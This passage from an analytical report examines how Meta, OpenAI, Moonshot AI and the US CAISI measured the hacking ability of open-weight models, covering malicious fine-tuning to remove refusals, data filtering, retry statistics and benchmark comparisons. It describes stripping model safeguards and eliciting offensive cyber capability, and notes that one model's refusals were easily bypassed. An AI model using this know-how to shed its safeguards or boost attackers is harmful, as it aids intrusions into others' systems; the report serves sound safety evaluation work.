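Meta based its case for releasing Llama 3 partly on low scores. Wan and colleagues also argued that the release would add little risk, because the model's risks were comparable to those of other leading models, open and closed. This argument about marginal risk is stronger for some of the tests than for others.

Comparing Llama 3 with other models works best for phishing. The judge rated Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B, and attackers could already download Qwen. Even if the simulated victims were unrealistic, they were equally unrealistic for both models. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher than Llama, despite being a commercial model with its refusals in place.

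On Meta's exploitation test, however, Llama 3 405B beat every model in the comparison, including the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, so on this test its release gave people a more capable model to download than they had before. Meta could still argue that the capability was low, but that argument depends on the absolute score, which Naptime put in doubt. The autonomous test gave mixed evidence, because Llama 3 405B performed much like GPT-4 Turbo but completed a wider range of middle-level tasks than the open-weight Qwen 2 72B.

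GPT-4 Turbo is a poor baseline for judging an open release because its developer can monitor and ban attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue more broadly in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to consider which tools attackers would adopt and how much damage they could do, as well as the model's capabilities.

Weak elicitation can hide differences between models, even when every model gets the same prompt. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. With Naptime's tools and the same number of attempts, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. A developer that relies on comparisons with similar models therefore needs to know, before release, whether its own model could score much higher with a better test setup.

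Meta had decent evidence that Llama 3 405B wouldn't make phishing much worse than existing open-weight models did. Its evidence about hacking was weaker, because it had tested the model with little help and compared it mostly with other models that had equally little help.

### Later versions of CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval 4, which Meta began releasing in 2025, keeps the phishing, exploitation and autonomous attack tests, according to Meta's documentation. Its new tests cover defence. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) tests whether models can repair 136 real bugs in C and C++ software. In a trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, the models produced a patch that stopped the original crash about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% of bugs received a patch that also passed deeper automatic checks. Even those checks were too lenient, as security experts accepted only five of the 12 passing patches they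 reviewed.

The other main addition, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), tests models on the work of security analysts. It is a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, and it uses multiple-choice questions about malware activity logs and reports on attackers. To get a question right, a model had to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. Models got 15% to 28% of the malware questions right. Those that could read images got 43% to 53% of the questions about reports right when given only pictures of the pages.

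## Tests on models fine-tuned for hacking

When Meta tested Llama 3 405B, it gave the model little help and no extra training in hacking. A year later, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could achieve by training a model further. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, the company trained a private copy to comply with harmful requests and solve hacking challenges, then tested it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and reported that it barely improved the model's hacking.

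OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for releasing the weights. Other researchers have raised the scores of open-weight models much further with far less money, so it matters why OpenAI's attempt gained so little.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, gpt-oss-120b as shipped was below High in all three.

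Wallace and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could push the model to High in biology or hacking. They imagined someone with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train an existing model much further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. For the test, OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. That system is probably better than what most real attackers have. Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own training cost.

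They criticised earlier developers, including Meta, for estimating harm from how often the released version of a model refused requests. Tse and colleagues also consider testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release.

### Training it to comply, then to hack

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To remove refusals, Wallace and colleagues rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

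The researchers also trained the hacking version of the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from high-school and university contests and an unrated collection. These covered code-breaking, reverse engineering, attacks on programs and websites, and forensics. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. CTFs suit this kind of training because a computer can score every attempt.

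Solutions to old CTF challenges are often online, and a model with a browser could look them up. Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to list the sites that held solutions or source code, then blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's hidden string or, in most cases, its name, and they saw no cheating.

OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. It ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This is much more generous than judging a model on one attempt.

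Wallace and colleagues also used five small cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to break into an online shop through a database flaw, find leaked passwords and move between several machines. The team had no human scores for comparison, but expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs.

### A slight gain, and zeros on the ranges

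The extra training slightly improved the model's score on professional CTFs, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, one of OpenAI's most capable released models at the time. OpenAI reported that the hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional CTFs. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable.

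The paper's margins of error may be too narrow. Wallace and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals but calculated them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. The intervals also reflect only the variation between attempts at the same challenges, and a different set of professional challenges could have given a different score. Wider intervals would make the slight gain even harder to distinguish from chance.

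No model solved any cyber range without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them. The unaided scores, all zero, couldn't show whether fine-tuning had helped, because a model that completed most of an attack would have scored the same as one that never got started. They are still evidence that the models lacked skills they would need to carry out a whole attack alone.

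Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the CTF scores. They trained the model on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, had it choose the best of several next actions at each step, and allowed more attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

### Was general skill the bottleneck?

Training gpt-oss to stop refusing couldn't help much on the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them. The same training produced a large gain on one set of questions about biological threats, where the original model had scored zero only because it refused to answer.

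The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that attempts failed mostly because of problems that could affect any long computer task. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made too little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. They concluded that its general skill as an agent was the limit. gpt-oss had already had extensive training in that skill, so training on a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

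This explanation fits what Wallace and colleagues saw, but they didn't test it directly, such as by training another copy on ordinary computer tasks and checking whether its hacking improved. The training set may also have been too small or too narrow. They acknowledge that it had plenty of code-breaking challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used a simple scaffold, and cite other research in which a model did better by keeping track of its progress and delegating tasks to copies of itself.

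If they are right about the bottleneck, the result is less reassuring than it looks. Developers of ordinary coding agents are working on these same weaknesses, and a better scaffold could warn a model about slow commands or remind it of an approach it had dropped. Attackers could benefit from that work without collecting any hacking data.

The scores are the highest that OpenAI managed to get from the model, not necessarily the "worst-case" estimate described in the paper's title. According to the model card, they are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

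### Compared with o3 and no open model

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below High for hacking because o3 was below High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3. This is an argument about absolute risk. To measure marginal risk, OpenAI would also have needed to test the best open-weight models that attackers could already download.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on biology, but their only outside baseline for hacking was o3. They explain that even the most capable released models were well below High in hacking, so o3 seemed a sufficient comparison. But o3 was a closed model, which makes it a poor baseline for an open release, as GPT-4 Turbo was in Meta's tests. The paper therefore doesn't show whether gpt-oss was the best open-weight hacker of August 2025 or an average one, though later US government tests of DeepSeek's models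 did include gpt-oss.

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". A direct comparison supports this for biology, but the only support for hacking is that the model scored low and below o3.

### METR's review and the missing threshold

Outsiders couldn't easily check whether the fine-tuned model was below High, because OpenAI hadn't published the scores that would count as High. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised this problem when it reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release.

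METR's review was narrow and didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve its elicitation or add useful tests. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of an earlier trial on o4-mini, a closed model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

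METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Three of these concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and none was about hacking alone. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, though the figures in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. In the hacking tests, it tried a stronger scaffold and plotted how scores rose with more attempts.

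METR also wanted clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions through a "holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. METR's account of the answer doesn't mention a threshold for hacking.

The comparison with o3 is weaker without a published threshold. The scores show that gpt-oss did worse than o3, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's statement that o3 was itself below the High threshold. A published threshold would also have shown how far gpt-oss was from High. A model that scores three points below o3 is close to High if the threshold is just above o3's score, but far from it if the threshold is 40 points higher.

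### From 28 tries to 367

An attacker who fails can often try again, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on the professional CTFs.

Suppose every attempt at every challenge has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − 0.95^k

which gives 46% after 12 attempts and 76% after 28. A model that looks weak on a single attempt could therefore solve most of the challenges after a few dozen.

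Wallace and colleagues' estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts. They fitted a curve of the form

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and α reflects how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, retries have diminishing value. With p at 5%, reaching 75% only after 367 attempts would require an α of about 0.56, which makes those 367 attempts worth about 27 independent ones.

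They attribute the diminishing value of extra attempts to correlation between attempts. A model that misunderstands a challenge once is likely to misunderstand it again. Differences in difficulty produce the same pattern. For example, if 20 of 100 challenges are fairly easy, with a 23% chance of success per attempt, and 80 are very hard, with a 0.5% chance, the average is still 5%. After 28 attempts at each challenge, the model would have solved nearly all of the easy ones but only about ten of the hard ones, for a total of about 30. Reaching 75 would take more than 230 attempts at each challenge.

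The figure of 367 is rough because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the 12 attempts that OpenAI usually reports, using a method that Wallace and colleagues themselves call naive. Its significance also depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can run hundreds of attempts on a private machine without anyone noticing, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end chip. On a live network, hundreds of failed attacks would probably alert the defenders.

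### Cheap gains on other open models

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish two kinds of target. Some, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, can be reset or copied. Others, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, keep a record of what happened and may allow only one serious attempt.

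One study gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend more than 27,000 times as much. The study used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it mainly on 36 high-school CTF challenges. The attacker couldn't get help from experts or stronger models. Where the target could be reset, the model's success rate rose from 58% (about 21 challenges) to over 81% (at least 29), a relative increase of more than 40%.

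Most of the improvement came from using the model differently rather than training it. The best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and then try again. Allowing more attempts, or more steps per attempt, also helped a lot. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it got better at challenges it hadn't seen. But when they trained it for longer, its attempts became more alike, so retrying helped less.

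These results conflict with OpenAI's less than the percentages suggest. Wei and colleagues measured improvement from the success rate on a single attempt, so they counted the benefit of retries as improvement. OpenAI's pass@12 scores already allowed up to 12 attempts, so they included much of that benefit before any fine-tuning. High-school challenges are also easier than the professional ones in OpenAI's final test, so a small change in method can turn more near misses into successes.

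*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from training. The researchers built 658 practice challenges from a public archive and had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on 486 of the successful runs. For *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers had trained the same Qwen3 models on 9,464 synthetic runs, made without live practice systems. The table shows the percentage of challenges solved on a single attempt, as Zhuo and colleagues report it.

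| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 synthetic runs | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTFs | 65.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| University CTFs | 4.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Cybench (professional) | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| All challenges | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 30.3 |

Fine-tuning on the 486 runs raised the number of Cybench tasks Qwen3-32B solved from about two to seven, out of 40. Overall, the model ended up close to DeepSeek-V3, a larger model that anyone could already download and one of the two that had produced the runs. The fine-tuned model could still help attackers, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

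OpenAI had tried the same kind of training on gpt-oss, using solutions from the forerunner of o3, and saw no improvement. This supports its view that gpt-oss already had most of the general skills that such training teaches. A result from another small model also supports this view. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on automatically generated code-breaking puzzles, and it learned to use its tools reliably. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss to use tools before the hacking training began.

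But a weak starting model can't explain every gain. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a team of seven trained three recent Qwen models for hacking and improved their results by an average of 10.49% on CTFs and 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software. The amount of training data could matter too. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B improved almost linearly as they added runs to its training data, up to the 486 they had. Perhaps gpt-oss would have improved more with several thousand varied challenges than it did with 264.

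Refusals also affect how much fine-tuning appears to achieve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and measured dangerous knowledge and skills in biology, chemistry and hacking before and after. Scores rose substantially, more so in larger models. Some of that rise may come from the models refusing less, but fewer refusals couldn't have raised gpt-oss's hacking scores.

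A developer therefore can't assume that its model would respond to malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss did. The most useful report would give scores for the model as released, with refusals removed, and after training for hacking, and would test each version with both a single attempt and many attempts per task. OpenAI came close to this, and its negative result is good evidence about one model under one training recipe. The outside studies show that other open-weight models could be improved more, sometimes for very little money.

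### When small steps add up

The best open-weight models changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the company compared gpt-oss's biology results mainly with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which made gpt-oss look less risky even though it was no less capable. OpenAI added both models to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

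That conclusion was reasonable by the marginal standard, but it didn't address the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up. Imprecise tests make this harder to notice. If a test can't reliably detect a gain of less than five points, six developers in a row could each truthfully report no significant difference from the best model available, while the best score rose by more than 20 points. Some margins of error in OpenAI's tests were several points wide.

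Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold. Outsiders can hold a developer to its threshold only if the developer publishes it in advance, which OpenAI had not done for High.

Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. They thought developers would then need new protections, such as ways to stop users training a model for particular tasks. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, and Moonshot later tried filtering out hacking material. Progress in hacking hasn't slowed since. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. But they warned developers to consider absolute risk too, because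 a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond without a clear leap by any single model.

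## A test of removing hacking data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI trained a private copy of its model to be better at hacking, then published the ordinary one. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, instead removed hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. It compared this model with a similar version trained on the full data. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, the filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered one 90.5%.

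Moonshot announced both figures in late October, when it began offering the model through its apps and paid interface. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face. The test was therefore done before the weights were released, and outsiders had less than two weeks to consider the results before anyone could download the model.

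### Where the skill came from

K3.1 Pro is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a detailed commentary on the launch post, Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks mixed into the reinforcement learning and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between initial training on general text and post-training.

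For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier mentions no change to the initial training, from which a model can also learn a lot about security. Developers who filter data this way also have to decide whether to remove material useful for both attack and defence, such as a lesson on repairing memory errors.

### Real flaws in the Linux kernel and Node.js

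Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs many web services. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections against this switched on. These tasks are much closer to real hacking than Meta's 100-line practice programs, and the recent flaws make it less likely that the model saw a finished exploit in training. But the hint makes the test a poor measure of how well the model finds flaws unaided.

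Maier reports that the model had three attempts at each task, so 81.0% isn't its success rate on a single try. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
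|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (released) | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The test is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it. It appears to be small, because all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks would have to contain 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21, to produce these percentages.

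The 9.5-point reduction after filtering is a difference of two tasks out of 21. Suppose the filtered model failed two tasks that the unfiltered one solved, and the two did equally well on the rest. If filtering made no difference, the filtered model would be the one to fail both tasks one time in four. With 42 tasks, the same percentage gap would be four tasks, and the chance would fall to one in 16. Removing security data plausibly weakens a model's hacking ability, and the result points that way, but a test this small can't distinguish a 9.5-point reduction from almost none, or from one twice as large.

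The improvement over K3 is much clearer. Even with only 21 tasks, a rise from seven solved to 17 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Twice the failures, or a few more attempts

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. This could matter a lot for an attack that needs several exploits to work in a row. If each of three exploits succeeded independently at the rates Moonshot reported, the chance that all three would work would fall from 74% to 53%.

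It matters much less to an attacker who needs one exploit and can keep trying. Two independent tries with an 81% chance of success would produce at least one success

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

of the time, which is better than the unfiltered model's score. Since the 81% already allows for three attempts, two such tries would mean six attempts in all.

Real retries gain less than this because, as with gpt-oss, a model tends to fail the same hard tasks again. In the extreme case, K3.1 Pro would solve 17 of the 21 tasks almost every time and never solve the other four. Its score would then stay at 81% however often it tried, and filtering would have permanently removed its ability to solve two tasks.

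The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the gpt-oss example above, retries lost value at a rate described by an α of 0.56. If the same rate applied to K3.1 Pro, six attempts would give

1 − 0.19^(2^0.56) ≈ 91%

which is about what the unfiltered model achieved in three. On that assumption, filtering would make an attacker run the model roughly twice as many times to get the same result. Attackers can practise against the Linux kernel or Node.js on their own machines, so the main cost to them would be computing. Moonshot could narrow this range by publishing the success rates of both versions after one attempt, three attempts and a few dozen.

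### The case for filtering

The main argument for filtering is that it changes the weights, so users can't undo it as easily as they can remove refusals. To add the missing skill, they would need suitable training data, the expertise to use it and enough hardware to train a very large model. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has. The model's size would stop most casual attackers from retraining it themselves, but they could still download a copy that someone else had retrained.

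Filtering also seems compatible with a strong general model. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But without a score for the unfiltered version, we can't tell how much the filtering reduced coding ability, if at all.

### Most of the skill survived

The unfiltered K3.1 Pro's exploit score was about 57 points higher than K3's. Removing the security data reduced that gain by less than ten points, or about a sixth. The filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

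OpenAI suggested, but didn't test, that limited general skill as an agent was holding back gpt-oss's hacking. Moonshot came close to testing this when it gave K3 a great deal of general training, tried to leave out the security material, and got a model that was far better at writing exploits. The result supports OpenAI's view, though not conclusively, because some security material may have got through the filter. It also suggests that filtering will have a limited effect on hacking as long as developers keep making their models better at programming.

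Fine-tuning might also restore what the filter removed. Practice challenges and write-ups of old flaws are easy to find online, and Zhuo and colleagues improved a much smaller model with only 486 successful runs. OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss offers limited reassurance, because Moonshot's comparison suggests that the security data an attacker would put back does help K3.1 Pro, at least a little.

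A developer can test this directly by applying malicious fine-tuning to the filtered model and running the exploit test again. If the score climbed back to 90% after a few days of training, the filter would offer little protection against a capable attacker. If it stayed near 81% after a serious effort, that would be good evidence that filtering works. Neither Maier nor the press accounts mention such a test, and Moonshot appears to have reported results only for the filtered and unfiltered versions.

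Removing hacking data also makes the model less useful to defenders. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot argued that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But a team checking an old program for flaws, or trying to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix, needs much of what Moonshot tried to remove. Small teams could lose the most, since a determined attacker has more reason than they do to retrain the model. The accounts of the launch don't compare how well the two versions find and repair flaws, so they don't show how large the loss is.

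### Behind the closed models, and just behind DeepSeek

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

This standard is relative, despite the word "absolute". It sets no level of hacking ability that would be too dangerous to publish, and it permits more whenever a closed model improves. A model that could break into almost anything would pass if a closed model could already do so three months earlier. The standard also uses closed models as the baseline for an open release, a weakness it shares with the comparisons for Llama 3 and gpt-oss.

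Moonshot's score for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash allows a better comparison, because attackers could already download that model. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 4.8 points above it and the filtered version 4.7 points below. By the marginal standard, the filter therefore kept the release from slightly raising the best open-weight score in this comparison. But if the test has 21 tasks, each gap is a single task. The comparison supports the claim that K3.1 Pro, with or without the filter, was about as good at writing exploits as a model already available.

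Releasing the model is harder to justify by the absolute standard. It can turn a hint about a recent flaw into a working exploit for most of the real programs in the test. Maier considers its 81% score high for a model that anyone can download, and notes that filtering did not bring the ability down to a low level. The model had three attempts and, as far as Moonshot has reported, no extra training in hacking, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

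### Outside tests since the release

The UK and US institutes tested the earlier K3 in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By early December, neither appeared to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. K3's results can't substitute for one because Moonshot's own test shows a large difference between the two models.

The safety research group FAR.AI tested K3.1 Pro's refusals and found them easy to get around (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). That makes the model's remaining hacking skill more important, but the test didn't measure that skill.

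Researchers with enough hardware could now retrain the public weights on security data and score the model on a public exploit benchmark before and after to see how much it improves. To find out whether they had restored everything the filter removed, they would also need the unfiltered version, or at least its score on the same benchmark.

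## US government benchmark tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Moonshot scored K3.1 Pro on an exploit test that nobody else can run. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives models from several developers the same tests on its own machines and publishes the scores. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it reported on the hacking ability of three DeepSeek models, then Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The best closed US models scored well above all of them. CAISI tested each model after its weights were public.

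America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy document, directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI said when it released the first DeepSeek evaluation that it must also assess the adoption of foreign models, the state of international competition in AI, and possible foreign influence through AI systems. Its reports therefore cover mathematics, cost and political censorship as well as hacking, and they mostly measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Comparisons with other open-weight models, which the reports sometimes include, are more useful for judging a release.

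### Running the models as a downloader would

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers. They avoided Z.ai's own service and other companies' hosted copies, which might have behaved differently. An attacker who downloads the model would run it in much the same way.

CAISI had to use the closed US models through cloud services. For the hacking tests, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off, so that the scores would reflect skill. It did not remove the refusals trained into each model. The public gets the closed models with the filters on, so the gap in scores probably overstates the gap in what an ordinary attacker could get from each model.

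Running a model with the wrong settings can make it look worse than it is. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce their published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced a score on a mathematics contest. These checks would catch a badly broken installation, but they test only question answering, so they could miss a fault that appears only when the model uses tools over a long task.

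The scaffold was a basic agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software. On most tasks CAISI also capped the amount of text the model could process, which it measured in weighted tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input gets large because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads 200,000 new ones, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 400,000 + 46,000 + 400,000 = 846,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit of one million for its CTF challenges.

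Giving each model the same scaffold and budget makes the comparison fairer, but this budget is small. DeepSeek lists V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, and someone trying to break into a particular company could easily spend a hundred times that.

### The four hacking benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. CAISI has used four for hacking.

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that Zhang and colleagues took from four competitions. The first human team to solve each challenge took between two minutes and almost 25 hours.

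CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real web applications, such as content management systems and AI tools. "CVE" refers to a public catalogue of known flaws, each with its own number. According to *CVE-Bench* (2025), the original version has 40 flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. CAISI uses its own version, which combines some of these flaws with private tasks.

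CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built, has 285 difficult CTF challenges from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards up to 16 flags for milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and CAISI reports the percentage of flags captured. Since the model sees the patch, the test is closer to attacking people who haven't installed an update than to discovering a new flaw.

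The older benchmarks soon became too easy for the best models. *CyberEvolver* (2026) cites published results showing that agents in the original March 2025 CVE-Bench study solved at most 12.5% of the tasks, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the original version by February 2026. By July 2026, CAISI classed Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" but still used their results to estimate a model's overall hacking ability.

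### gpt-oss ahead of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. In December, CAISI published these hacking scores alongside those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out in November:

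| Model | Weights | Cybench (% solved) | CVE-Bench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss led all three DeepSeek models on both benchmarks. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss compared its hacking ability only with that of o3, a closed model, so these results help by adding a comparison with other open-weight models. gpt-oss came out in early August 2025, a few weeks before V3.1, so the strongest of the three DeepSeek models that attackers could then download was R1-0528. gpt-oss beat it by 14 points on Cybench, or between five and six tasks, and by about six points on CVE-Bench.

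That is some evidence that gpt-oss gave attackers a better open-weight model than they had before. It isn't conclusive, because the table leaves out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were also available by then. OpenAI could still argue that the improvement was small or that the absolute level of ability was low.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. In late 2025, CAISI published an analysis of CVE-Bench logs that covers 15 tasks. If the scores come from the same 15, each task counts for 6.7 points, so gpt-oss's lead over V3.1 is less than one task. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, gpt-oss leads V3.1 by about four tasks and GPT-5 leads it by more than 13. GPT-5's lead is much harder to attribute to the choice of challenges.

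The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. Opus 4 came first on CVE-Bench but scored slightly below gpt-oss on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench but no higher on Cybench, and CAISI called it only a modest improvement overall. A developer that ran only one of these tests before release could easily misjudge how its model compared with others.

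### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), published on 1 May 2026, reported that the model solved 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only hacking benchmark in the evaluation. GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model.

The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the whole set. CAISI doesn't say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted, which affects how precise the score is. A score of 32% would have a standard error of just under three points on all 285 challenges, but about six points on a random sample of 60. Even a standard error of six points would be far too small to explain a gap of 39 points.

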